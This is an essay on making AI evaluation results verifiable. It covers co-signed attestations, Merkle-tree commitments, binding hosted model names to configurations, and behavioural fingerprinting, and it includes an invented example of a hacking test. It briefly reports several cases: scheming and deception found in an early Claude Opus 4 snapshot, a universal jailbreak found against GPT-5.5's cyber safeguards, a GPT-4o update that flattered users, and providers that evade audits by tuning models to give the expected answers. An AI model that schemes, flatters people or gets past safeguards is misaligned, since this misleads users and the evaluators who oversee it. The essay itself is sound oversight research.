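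Transcripts take up the most space, and developers are probably least willing to share them, but it's hard to find errors without them. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen benchmarks and compared the results, answer by answer, with the official records of HELM, a widely used harness. On one reasoning test, the official records for the Pythia models contained only empty answers, all scored as zero. In the rerun, the same models gave real answers and scored slightly above zero. On another test, the two runs used different examples because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows. Someone who saw only the average scores might have attributed both differences to chance.

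### What developers usually leave out

*Every Eval Ever* is also the name of a common format for evaluation results and of a public collection that uses it, which covered 22,235 models by May 2026. The format has fields for most of the items in the table, so the collection shows how often people report them. Averaged over the collection's 31 kinds of source, 100% of records included the model's name and 96% included the source of the test. Only 27% included the service that ran the model, and only 23% each included the temperature and the output limit.

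The Evaluation Cards site uses this collection to work out which scores have documented settings. EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* puts the share with "complete setup documentation" at about 3%. The underlying paper, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), reports that 48,698 of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one required setting, leaving 3.5% with every required setting documented.

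The paper sets a low standard for calling those 3.5% "complete", though. For an ordinary test, it requires only the temperature and the output limit, so a record could pass without any prompts, transcripts or scoring code. For tests of agents, it also requires the harness, a plan and the limits on the run. No agent result included the plan or the limits.

The site has since changed its rule. EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* lists eight items: decoding (settings such as temperature), reasoning budget, output length, harness, harness version, context handling, test set and number of attempts. An item counts only if it applies to the kind of test. EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* reports that, under this rule, 78% of 134,652 results leave out at least one item, so 22% pass. Output length and decoding are still the items most often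 missing, at 77% and 76%.

The reporting figures of 3% and 22% are not directly comparable, because the collection has more than doubled in size and the new rule is more lenient in some ways. Any one of several fields is now enough to satisfy an item, and the site skips agent-only items when a record doesn't show whether the test involved an agent. EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart* recommends giving the snapshot date with any quoted figure, which seems wise.

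These figures also describe what reached the collection, which may be less than what developers published. More than 70% of the results in *Every Eval Ever* came through alphaXiv, a site built around research papers, and a paper may report its temperature setting in an appendix that nobody copied into the collection. Still, Reuel and colleagues found 180 pairs of model and benchmark for which both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the required settings on average, and the developers' records contained none. This is worrying because developers' reports are what an evaluator would co-sign. An evaluator could therefore do some good just by refusing to sign an incomplete bundle.

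The *Every Eval Ever* format would be a reasonable basis for the bundle. It has a field for whether a lower score is better, which avoids confusion about whether "passing" a hacking task is good or bad. It also records separately when the test ran and when someone created the record, so a reader could notice that a developer signed March results in August. The format has no signature field and doesn't allow extra top-level fields, but an in-toto attestation keeps the signature outside the record anyway. The format makes a hash of the transcript file optional, but a co-signing scheme would have to require it.

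The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* treats each empty field as a claim the developer did not make. That's a fair rule for a public collection, which has to work with whatever people publish. In a signed bundle, it would be better to make the developer write "withheld" in any field it would otherwise leave empty, so that it can't pass off a deliberate omission as an oversight.

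### One short value for both parties to sign

The developer lists all the bundle's files in a manifest, and both parties sign the manifest's hash, which is 64 characters long however large the bundle is.

A plain manifest works well for a dozen files but less well for thousands of transcripts. To check one transcript, a reader needs the whole list, and the file names may give away what the tasks were about. A Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left, avoids both problems. Suppose there are four transcripts, T1 to T4, and H stands for calculating a hash:

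```
h1 = H(T1)    h2 = H(T2)    h3 = H(T3)    h4 = H(T4)
a  = H(h1 and h2 joined)    b  = H(h3 and h4 joined)
root = H(a and b joined)
```

To show that T3 belongs to the tree, the developer gives the reader T3, h4 and a. The reader calculates h3 from T3, then b from h3 and h4, and then the root from a and b. If the result matches the root the developer signed, T3 is unchanged. The reader doesn't need to see the other three transcripts to check this. Each extra hash in such a proof doubles the number of files the tree can hold, so a proof for one of 100 transcripts needs at most seven hashes, and a proof for one of a million needs about twenty.

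The root of the transcript tree can be one line in the manifest, alongside the hashes of the report, the settings and the scoring code. The parties still sign only the manifest's hash.

### Keeping a transcript secret and revealing it later

Developers often have good reasons to withhold transcripts. A transcript of a successful hacking task may amount to instructions for an attack, and if the test questions become public, later models may be trained on them. With a Merkle tree, a developer can commit to the transcripts now and publish them later. If the developer releases transcript 58 in 2028, when the weakness it describes no longer matters, anyone can check that it is the same transcript the developer committed to in 2026.

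A hash doesn't always keep a file secret. Nobody can reconstruct a long transcript from its hash, but if a file contains only the word "solved" or "failed", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. The developer should therefore add a long random number to each file before hashing it, and reveal that number only together with the file.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a similar tree for training data, so that a developer can show that one document was in the data without revealing the rest. It hashes each document without a random number. A proof for one document usually includes the hash of its neighbour, so someone who already had a copy of the neighbouring document could recognise it from that hash.

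The developer also shouldn't choose which transcripts to reveal, since it would be tempted to pick the ones that look good. A regulator could choose some at random after the developer has signed. If the developer had falsified five of the 100 transcripts, a random sample of ten would include at least one of them about 42% of the time, and a sample of thirty about 84%.

A hash shows that a hidden file hasn't changed since the signing, but not that the file was sound to begin with. The developer could have made up the transcript, used a faulty scoring program, or run the test three times and put only the lowest-scoring run in the tree. The documentation of CheckSeal, a small tool for signing records of checks, acknowledges that a seal "cannot prove a check was not run".

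If the manifest lists 100 tasks but the tree holds only 96 transcripts, someone can ask about the other four. The evaluator could keep an encrypted copy of the transcripts in case the developer later loses one or refuses to reveal it, since a file can't be recovered from its hash. But only someone who reads the hidden material can judge its quality. If only the developer has signed the root, the hospital has to trust the developer about everything beneath it.

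### An invented example from start to finish

This example is fictional. The hospital's developer has a model called Heron 2, which customers use through the developer's website. An outside organisation, Alder Evaluations, has agreed to review the hacking test.

The developer runs the test on 3 June 2026 with the settings in the table above, and the model solves 12 of the 100 tasks. The developer gathers the files, builds the tree of transcripts and makes the manifest, whose hash begins 7c1e. On 20 June it signs an attestation with this predicate: "We ran all 100 tasks once, with the settings in the bundle, and the model solved 12. We made no other runs of this test on this model." The developer then enters the attestation in a transparency log.

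The subject of this attestation is the bundle, identified by the manifest's hash. The bundle includes the hash of the model's files, so the signature covers that hash indirectly. The sentence about other runs is worth asking for even though no hash can prove it, because a developer that signs it falsely has told a specific lie under its own name, and an employee who knows about the other runs can expose it.

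Alder receives all the files, including the secret transcripts and their random numbers. It recalculates the root and the manifest's hash to make sure that it has the same bundle the developer signed. Then it does its checks and writes its own statement:

| Field | Alder's statement |
|---|---|
| Subject | Evaluation bundle 7c1e… (Heron 2, hacking test, version 1.3) |
| Refers to | The developer's attestation 93fa…, signed on 20 June 2026 |
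| What we did | We reran 30 tasks, which we drew at random after the developer had signed. We read the transcripts of the other 70. |
| What we found | The model solved 4 of the 30 tasks, as it did in the developer's run. We agree with the scoring of 69 of the other 70. |
| Disagreements | Task 58 should count as solved, which makes the score 13. The test does not support the report's conclusion that the model "cannot meaningfully assist attackers". |
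| Exceptions | In 14 of the failed tasks, the answer stopped at the output limit. We did not rerun these with a higher limit. We did not check whether the model on sale is the model tested. |
| Access | Twelve days, all transcripts and the scoring code. We used the model through the developer's service and took the hash of its files from the developer. |
| Replaces | No earlier statement |

Alder signs this statement on 14 July with its own key and enters it in the log. When the hospital considers buying access to Heron 2, its software does the following:

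1. It checks both signatures and confirms that each came from the account or key the hospital expects.
2. It checks that both attestations have the subject 7c1e, and that the one Alder refers to is the developer's.
3. It checks that the log contains both.
4. It downloads the public part of the bundle and recalculates the hashes. For the secret transcripts it has only the root.
5. It searches for any later statement by either party about the same bundle.

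If everything matches, someone at the hospital still has to read Alder's statement, because the software can't judge what it means. That person might not mind whether the score is 12 or 13, since both are well below the 20 that would trigger stricter safeguards. The 14 unfinished answers are more of a concern. Nobody has confirmed which model the developer's website uses either, and this is harder to confirm when a developer can change a hosted model at any time.

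In October, Alder reruns the 14 unfinished tasks with a limit of 32,000 tokens, and the model solves eight of them. This brings the score to 20 on the developer's count and 21 on Alder's, and either score is enough to trigger the safeguards. The July statement was accurate, but the hospital should no longer rely on it. Alder puts the new transcripts in a new bundle and signs a statement about that bundle, identifying the July statement as the one being replaced.

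### Who signs what, and in which order

Alder and the developer could instead have agreed on a single text and both signed it. Customers would have found it easier to read and would have known that both parties endorsed all of it. But the parties would have had to negotiate the wording, and Alder's disagreements might well have been softened or dropped.

Two separate statements also fit the Coalition for Secure AI's claimant model better, since the hospital can believe Alder about the reruns and still doubt the developer's count of the runs. A shared text might suit a few simple facts, such as the dates Alder had access, but separate statements seem better for nearly everything else.

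The developer should normally sign first. If it signs only after the review, it can adjust the bundle once it knows which tasks Alder picked, and Alder has no fixed document to refer to. But reviewers often find mistakes in drafts, and each correction would require a new bundle and a new signature. Customers could then see from the log that the report changed during the review. Developers may dislike this and ask for a private review of the draft first. In that case, the evaluator's statement should mention that it commented on earlier versions.

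If the evaluator runs a separate test, neither party needs to go first. Each can log the hash of its results before seeing the other's, so neither can later adjust its figures to bring them closer to the other's.

#### Recording disagreement

Disagreements would probably be common. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. One model, listed as Llama 3.2, scored 20.9% and 61.8% on the same benchmark. Some of these differences may not be real disagreements. Llama 3.2, for example, comes in several sizes and the records may concern different ones, which is another reason to identify the model by its hash.

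When two records in *Every Eval Ever* conflict, the maintainers keep both without ruling on which valid run is correct, though they can mark a record as disputed. Evaluation Cards similarly shows developers' and outsiders' results side by side without merging them. Co-signed evaluations could follow the same practice, and the developer could sign a reply to the evaluator's objections.

A developer can still keep quiet about an unfavourable statement. One remedy would be for the developer to name the evaluator in its own attestation, before it knows the evaluator's conclusions. If the developer's June statement included the words "Alder Evaluations is reviewing this bundle", the hospital would know to look for Alder's statement, and its absence would be a warning.

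#### Replacing earlier statements

Batzner and colleagues also propose a way to correct records, though they had not yet had to settle a dispute over contributed data. Nobody may change or delete an accepted record. To correct a small error, a contributor adds a new record that links to the original, and the original gets a note linking to the new one. If a record rests on faulty data, the maintainers mark it as retracted with a brief reason but keep it so that people can still reproduce earlier analyses.

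Signed statements can use most of this, but an earlier statement can't include a note pointing to its replacement. Adding one to Alder's July statement would change its content and invalidate the signature. The October statement can point back to the July one, but to get from July to October, the hospital's software has to search the log or an index of replacements.

The rules should also allow only the party that signed a statement to replace it. Otherwise the developer could sign a favorable new statement and declare that it replaces Alder's.

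### Existing tools and drafts

insideLLMs, a program for testing language models, is one of a few tools that already produce signed records of AI tests. According to its *Verifiable Evaluation*, each completed run produces a folder with the individual records, a manifest, a summary and a report. The user then runs separate commands to create attestations, sign them with Sigstore and verify the signatures. Users can also obtain SCITT receipts.

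This covers much of what the developer does in the invented example, but the documentation describes no step in which a second party adds its own statement. A sample manifest in insideLLMs' *Evidence for model behaviour* contains a hash of the prompt, a temperature of 0, a list of tools and the model's name, "llm-4.2". The signer is "k8s-runner-3", apparently an automated machine. A signature like this can show that nobody edited the results afterwards, which is useful inside a company, but it doesn't include an outside party's opinion. The documentation's example of checking a signer's identity requires only that the identity came from GitHub's automated build service, which many unrelated projects use, so a hospital would have to specify the exact account.

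The software company Akka has a similar feature for red-team runs, which are tests that attack a model to find its weaknesses. Akka's *Signed evidence* describes a signed in-toto statement that lists the version of the test data, the build of the system under test, the kinds of attack, the versions of the scoring rules and the hash of the final report. This is closer to a full evaluation bundle than the insideLLMs sample. Akka tells users to give the file to an auditor unchanged, so the auditor reads it but does not co-sign it. In Akka's list, "evaluator" means scoring software.

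Sharif's proposal covers far more of a model's life, with a chain of attestations for the training data, the model's files, any compressed version of those files, the deployed service and each answer the service gives. Each attestation contains the hash of the previous one, so a customer could in principle trace an answer back to the training data. The chain has no stage for evaluation, although one could fit between the model's files and the deployed service.

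The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the IETF, and has no standing as a standard. Its only author works at CyberSecAI. It is dated 31 March 2026 and was due to expire on 2 October. The heading "Standards Track" expresses the author's intention, not a decision by the IETF. Two other individual drafts deal with records that could go into a bundle. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz) covers agents' conversations, and *RER Run Artifact Format* (Cardillo) covers signed records of AI runs.

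Sharif's sample attestation for training data reports that a search found no poisoned documents, meaning documents planted to corrupt the model. Only the training pipeline signs the attestation, so a customer would have to trust the developer's own system that the search was thorough, much as the hospital has to trust its developer about the 12 out of 100.

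## Tying a signature to the model people actually use

In the invented example, Alder's statement refers to a bundle that contains the hash of Heron 2's files. The hospital never sees those files. It sends questions to the developer's website and gets answers from whatever model runs there, so both signatures could be valid even if no outsider has tested the model the hospital uses. How easily the hospital can rule this out depends mostly on whether the developer publishes the model's files.

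### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training that largely determine its answers. If Heron 2 were one of these open-weight models, the hospital could download the files, hash them and compare the result with the hash in the bundle. The OpenSSF Model Signing format exists for this purpose. Alder could also have tested the same files and computed the hash itself instead of taking it from the developer.

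But a hash matches only if the files are identical. Many people run a quantised model, which stores each weight with fewer bits (4 instead of 16, for example) so that it needs less memory. Quantisation changes the weight files, so their hashes no longer match the originals. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new data, has the same effect. A mismatch also doesn't show how much has changed. It could result from fixing a typo in a settings file or from training the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

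Quantisation can measurably change a model's behaviour. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a statistical test that can distinguish Google's Gemma-2-9b-it from its 4-bit version by their answers. Nobody knows whether a quantised Heron 2 would score differently on the hacking test until someone runs the test again, so the hospital should treat a mismatched model as untested, not as unsafe.

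An evaluator could also test the most popular quantised versions and sign a separate statement about each. Alternatively, whoever quantised the model could sign a statement that they made the new files from the original ones with a particular program. If the program always gives the same output, anyone can repeat the conversion and compare hashes. This establishes where the new files came from, but the score still applies only to the original files.

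### What a hosted model's name covers

When a company runs the model for its customers, the customers have no files to hash, only a name. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists what that name may cover: the weights, one or more system prompts (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question), a system for looking up documents, filters against misuse, settings such as temperature, the hardware and the serving software. The provider may also give the model tools, or route different customers to different versions. Each part can change while the name stays the same, which is called configuration drift.

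Such changes have caused trouble even when no one meant harm. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, then withdrew it within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested it a week earlier couldn't tell whether their results still applied. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites another case from 2025, in which faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse. The faults went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

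Ristea and Mavroudis offer three definitions that make the problem more precise:

- A **resolution** is a mapping from identifiers to system configurations. It takes a name and gives the configuration the name refers to, or nothing if the name can't be resolved.
- **Referential stability** means that an identifier leads to the same configuration throughout a stated context, such as a period, a country or a group of users. In symbols, stable(r, i, C) holds if the resolution r takes the identifier i to one configuration for every observation in the context C.
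- A claim is **bound** if the identifier it uses is stable over the context in which people will rely on the claim, and leads to an actual configuration. Otherwise it is **unbound**.

Suppose Alder had written only "Heron 2 solved 13 of 100 tasks", and customers everywhere would rely on this claim until December. In September, the developer gives European customers a new system prompt. The name "Heron 2" now refers to two configurations, so it isn't stable over that context and the claim is unbound, though it might still be true of the model Alder tested. Because stability depends on the context, the claim could still be bound for a hospital in Ohio that only needs it to hold in America.

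The definitions distinguish two ways a claim can fail. Alder might have miscounted, or it might have counted correctly on a system the hospital isn't using. If the hospital repeats the test and gets 25, it can't tell which happened unless the name always refers to the same system.

Git, a program that tracks versions of software, has several kinds of identifier. A hash always refers to the same saved version. A tag such as "release 1.4" is supposed to do the same, but someone can move it to a different version. A branch name is meant to refer to the newest version. Hosted model names look like tags, but they often refer to whichever version is newest, as branch names do.

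Ristea and Mavroudis count a name as unstable when it leads to configurations that are "materially different", but someone still has to decide which differences are material. A new graphics card probably isn't a material difference, while a new misuse filter may be, depending on the claim.

### The test of OpenAI's system_fingerprint

Providers could solve part of this problem by labelling each answer with the configuration that produced it. OpenAI had a field for this, `system_fingerprint`, and advised developers to treat a new value as a sign that the system behind the model had changed. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the field could serve as a stable reference.

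Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 values, 11,600 from each of six model names. For each measurement, they sent 100 identical requests with a fixed prompt, a temperature of zero and a fixed seed (a number that makes random choices repeatable). All requests came from one American account at one internet address. Only the time varied, so any variation in the field had to come from OpenAI's side.

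| Model name requested | Share of the most common value | Different values |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

None of the six names was stable enough to support a claim, including the four dated names that many researchers cite because OpenAI presents them as fixed snapshots. The values still carried some information. The plain name gpt-4o shared 121 values with the August 2024 snapshot, which fits OpenAI's documentation that gpt-4o points to that snapshot. Two of the other snapshots shared no values with any other name.

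OpenAI has never published exactly what the field covers, and a new value may mean only that a request reached a different kind of server. We therefore can't conclude that GPT-4.1 changed its behaviour 223 times.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for that reading. Some providers return the probabilities a model assigned to the most likely next tokens. The researchers sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (addresses where software can reach a hosted model) and looked for sudden jumps in those probabilities. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, including gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which they watched from June to December 2025, a few months before it returned 129 different fingerprints to Ristea and Mavroudis.

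The two studies cover different months, and the one-letter test flagged only large jumps. Still, the most likely explanation seems to be that most new fingerprints reflect routine server changes. The hospital therefore can't rely on the field to spot the one change that matters, because the fingerprint changes too often. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

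The one-letter test found 37 suspected changes across all providers, 34 of them in open-weight models. So open-weight models, which are the easiest to identify by hash, can be among the least predictable once another company hosts them. The researchers asked some of the providers about the changes they had found by mid-2025. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply.

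### When the tested version isn't the released one

A stable name doesn't help if the evaluator tested a different version from the one people use. Outside evaluators often work before release, while the developer is still training the model, so they receive a saved snapshot of it, called a checkpoint.

In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo found such high rates of scheming and deception that it advised against deploying the snapshot "either internally or externally". Anthropic attributed the findings largely to the snapshot's tendency to obey harmful system prompts, which Anthropic had not yet fixed. It then released a later version, for which it had no results from the same tests. Based on similar scenarios of its own, Anthropic believed this version behaved roughly like models already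 in use.

Anthropic may well have been right about the released model, and it published an embarrassing finding that it could have withheld. But the outside evidence concerned a snapshot that customers could not use, and only Anthropic offered reassurance about the released model. A signature from Apollo would have been valid and would have bound its claim to the snapshot, but it would not have settled anything about the released model.

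Mismatches like this are partly a sign that testing works. If an evaluator finds a serious fault, the developer should fix it, and the repaired model will have a new hash. An evaluation that prompts more fixes may therefore describe the model on sale less accurately.

Other mismatches between tested and released models have less to do with repairs. In December 2024, OpenAI invited the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, to test a preview of its o3 model. The preview scored 76%, or 88% with far more computing power. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the o3 released the following April scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium. The high setting returned too few answers to score. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, and that the release didn't offer the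 computing power used for the preview.

That same month, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model. LMArena, a site that ranks models by letting people choose between pairs of answers, had given a high rating to "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said this version was customised to appeal to human voters and that Meta's reading of the site's rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena changed its policies and added the public version, which ranked below several older models.

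Meta had partly disclosed the difference. Its launch text, which Willison also quotes, credited the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version", but few readers would have understood from this that they could not download the model that earned that score. If LMArena had required the hash of the files behind each entry, anyone who downloaded Maverick could have spotted the mismatch within minutes.

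The problem also affects safeguards, which developers can change right up to launch. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work, a method of getting past all of GPT-5.5's safeguards against dangerous cyber requests. OpenAI said that it had addressed the weakness, and that its external red-teaming campaigns confirmed that the final configuration blocked every verified serious jailbreak. The published assurance that the fix worked therefore rests on OpenAI's account, not the institute's.

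Such cases seem to be common. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, quotes system cards in which METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5, and the UK institute tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. An AI model did the research for this list and a person spot-checked it, so some details may be wrong. Even without a hash, it helps to state clearly which version was tested. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) specifies that it had the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. A hash would let other people check that the checkpoint METR tested was the final one.

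### A signed link from the name to the files

The simplest remedy is for the developer to sign a statement saying which configuration the model's name refers to. For Heron 2 it might read: "From 1 July 2026, the name heron-2 refers to the files with root hash 5be0…, system prompt 2d17… and filter version 8, with no tools. We will publish a new statement before we change any of these." If the developer enters this in a transparency log, the hospital can compare the root hash with the one in Alder's bundle.

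This works well against unintentional drift, which Ristea and Mavroudis treat as the ordinary case. Someone at the company has to keep the statement up to date, and that alone should prevent many accidents. If the developer tests two system prompts on different customers, it has to list both in the statement and specify which customers get each.

It doesn't prove anything about a dishonest developer, because the hospital can't look inside the servers. Like the developer's signed claim about other test runs, it is useful mainly because an employee could expose it if it were false. Secure hardware could reduce the need to trust the developer by signing each answer together with evidence of the configuration that produced it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest running the same code and weights in such hardware during both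 evaluation and deployment, but warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

### Recognising a model by its behaviour

Outsiders can also try to recognise a model from its answers, without the provider's help. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a cheap test designed with relays in mind. These companies resell access to other companies' models and could save money by substituting a cheaper one.

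Their method relies on the fact that models are bad at choosing at random. Asked to pick a number from a list, each model has favourites, and the favourites differ between models. The test works as follows:

1. The auditor writes five simple questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers.
2. The auditor puts each question 1,000 times to an endpoint that it trusts to serve the real model, and counts the answers. These counts are the model's fingerprint.
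3. The auditor puts each question 50 times to the suspect endpoint.
4. For each question, a chi-squared test compares the two sets of counts. It gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both endpoints answered in the same way.
5. A formula combines the five p-values into one, and the auditor rejects the endpoint if the result is 0.05 or less.

The combining formula first turns each p-value into a score and takes the average, T. It then turns the average back into a p-value:

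```
T = average of tan(π × (0.5 − p)) over the questions
combined p = 0.5 − arctan(T) / π
```

Suppose four questions show no difference (p = 0.5) and one shows a strong difference (p = 0.001). The first four score zero and the fifth scores about 318, so the average score, T, is about 64 and the combined p-value is about 0.005. A plain average of the p-values would have been 0.4, and the auditor would have missed the difference. This matters because two models may give the same answers when asked for a favourite colour and differ only when asked for a favourite number.

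Miao and colleagues tested each of 16 models posing as each of the other 15. Most substitutions produced strong evidence of the switch, even between models from the same family. For the four models studied more closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. An audit of those models cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, and collecting a reference fingerprint cost less than a dollar.

Alder could collect such a fingerprint during its twelve days of access and include it in a bundle. The hospital could then ask the same questions every week and compare the counts. At that price, there seems to be little reason for an evaluator of a hosted model to skip this, although the result needs careful reading.

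#### False alarms and missed changes

The fingerprint describes behaviour, which depends on more than the model's weights. Miao and colleagues found that changes to the settings could make the test reject an endpoint that still served the right model. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that system prompts added by providers cause text-based tests to flag a substitution when the provider has not made one. It proposes comparing the tools a model chooses for a task instead of the text it writes.

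TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) takes another approach to the problem that honest hosts of an open-weight model choose different temperatures, repetition penalties and default prompts, mostly without documenting them. It measures how improbable each answer is under a local copy of the claimed model, adjusts for any shift that affects all the answers together, then counts the answers that remain very improbable. On 26 endpoints that appeared to be honest, it raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits.

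API-TAIL tests whether a provider is sending some requests to a cheaper model. With 200 requests, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting a 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings. But it almost never detected a substitute that was the previous version of the same model, served from the developer's own platform with default settings, even when a quarter of the answers came from the old version. The hospital mostly needs to tell a model from its predecessor, which is much harder than telling unrelated models apart.

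Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues aim only to detect that something has changed. At a temperature of zero, a model usually gives the same first word every time. For some inputs, however, two words are almost exactly tied, and a tiny change to the weights breaks the tie. The researchers found such inputs for 53 endpoints and monitored the endpoints for 23 days. Eight showed lasting changes. The hosting company Together AI confirms one of these in its changelog, which shows that requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 had started going to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. The researchers estimate that checking an endpoint every hour would cost about 52 cents a year.

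A test this sensitive will also react to harmless changes, and it can't show what changed. A more tolerant test might miss a little fine-tuning that removes important refusals. An alarm from either kind should lead the hospital to ask the developer about it and perhaps rerun part of the hacking test, but it doesn't prove bad faith.

#### A provider that knows the questions

All these tests are much weaker against a provider that tries to defeat them. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* points out that if a provider recognises an auditor's unusual questions, it can send them to the original model and everything else to a substitute. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a subtler method, the concealed update, in which a provider changes the model and then tunes the new one to give the old answers to the expected questions. They accept that no test of this kind can catch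 a provider that has optimised against it.

Their partial answer is to split the questions into a public set, which lets anyone repeat the check, and a private set, which the auditor changes over time. If results on the public questions stay the same but results on the private ones change, the provider has probably adapted to the public set. The auditor's requests also have to look like ordinary traffic, with varied accounts, locations and patterns of use.

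Alder could publish the public questions in the bundle and commit to the private ones by hash, as the developer did with its secret transcripts. It could then show later that it hadn't picked the private questions after seeing the answers. Monitoring would still depend on what the provider allows. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models used through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. One-token monitoring through that route stopped working, though there's no sign that OpenAI meant to obstruct auditors.

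### A record of changes since the test

Identifying a change doesn't settle whether the old result still holds. For this the hospital needs an audit trail that starts with the tested version and lists every later change, with hashes, dates and any tests that someone repeated. An invented trail for Heron 2 might look like this:

| Date | Configuration | Tests repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June | Files 5be0…, filter version 8 | The full hacking test |
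| 2 November | Same files, filter version 9 | None |
| 16 November | Files a94c…, after further training | 20 of the 100 tasks, by Alder |

If each entry includes the hash of the one before, the developer can't remove an entry from the middle without detection. The developer can still fail to record a change in the first place, so behavioural tests are a useful check on the trail. If the fingerprint jumps and there is no matching entry, the developer should explain why.

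A trail would also have helped in the Claude Opus 4 case. It could have listed the snapshot that Apollo tested, the later training and the final model, and shown that Apollo's tests should have been repeated on the final model but were not. Even a small rerun on that model, arranged before launch, would have given customers some outside evidence about the model they were getting.

### Statements that lapse

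In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to come with explicit assumptions and validity conditions, and to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. They would combine occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, with reviews after major events and constant automated monitoring of things that change quickly.

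ARC Prize did something similar by hand. At the top of ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) is a note from April 2025 which explains that the released o3 is not the version in the article. Anyone who opens the article sees the warning. A signed statement can't gain a note after signing, and a hospital's software would go on accepting its signature for years, so the conditions have to be in the statement from the start. Alder's July statement might have included these:

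- It covers the files with root hash 5be0…, without tools and with an output limit of at most 4,000 tokens.
- It lapses when the developer announces different files or adds tools.
- It is suspended if the fingerprint test rejects the endpoint on two consecutive days, until Alder has looked into it.
- It expires on 14 January 2027 in any case.

The output limit would have mattered, because Alder found in October that with a 32,000-token limit the model solved enough extra tasks to trigger stricter safeguards. A hospital that had raised its own limit in August would have known at once that the July statement no longer covered its setup.

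Only the expiry date takes effect automatically, because the hospital's software can check it against the calendar. The other conditions depend on an honest announcement, a reliable test or an attentive person, so every statement should probably have an expiry date too.

Suspending a signature is better than cancelling it when the trigger is a statistical test. A daily test that wrongly rejects an unchanged model 5% of the time would produce about 18 false alarms a year. Requiring two rejections in a row would reduce that to about one, if the errors are independent.

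The conditions should also fit the claim. Whether a model can solve hacking tasks depends mainly on its weights, its tools and the limits on its effort, so a new misuse filter needn't affect a score from tests that ran without filters. But a claim that the safeguards block hacking requests depends mainly on the filter, so it should lapse the day the filter is replaced. If Alder put both findings in one statement with one set of conditions, either the score would lapse too often or the claim about safeguards would last too long.

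## What the evaluator checks before signing

Signing a statement takes seconds, but the work behind it can take anything from a minute to several months. Before Alder signs anything about Heron 2, it has to decide how much it is prepared to claim. It could sign any of these six statements, which run roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Statement | Access the evaluator needs | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
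|---|---|---|---|
| "This file existed on 20 June" | The file's hash | Backdating and later changes | Anything wrong with the file from the start |
| "We watched the run" | A live view of the test | Invented results | Practice runs before the observers arrived |
| "We recomputed the score from the logs" | All transcripts, the solutions and the scoring code | Arithmetic mistakes, scoring bugs, missing tasks | False transcripts |
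| "We re-ran the test" | The same model version, prompts, harness and settings | Results that don't repeat | A badly designed test, or a small inflation of the score |
| "We ran our own tests" | The model, ideally without its safeguards, plus time and computing power | Leaked questions, or a test too weak to show what the model can do | Mistakes in the developer's own figures |
| "We agree with the conclusion" | The developer's reasoning and the evidence behind it, including internal evidence | Conclusions that go further than the evidence | Evidence that the developer held back |

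The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, groups outside assessments by purpose. Confirmation checks the developer's own work, robustness assessment applies methods the assessor chooses, and supplementation adds expertise or staff the developer lacks. Recomputing a score, re-running a test, and agreeing with a conclusion after tracing its reasoning are all forms of confirmation. Alder's own tests would count as robustness assessment.

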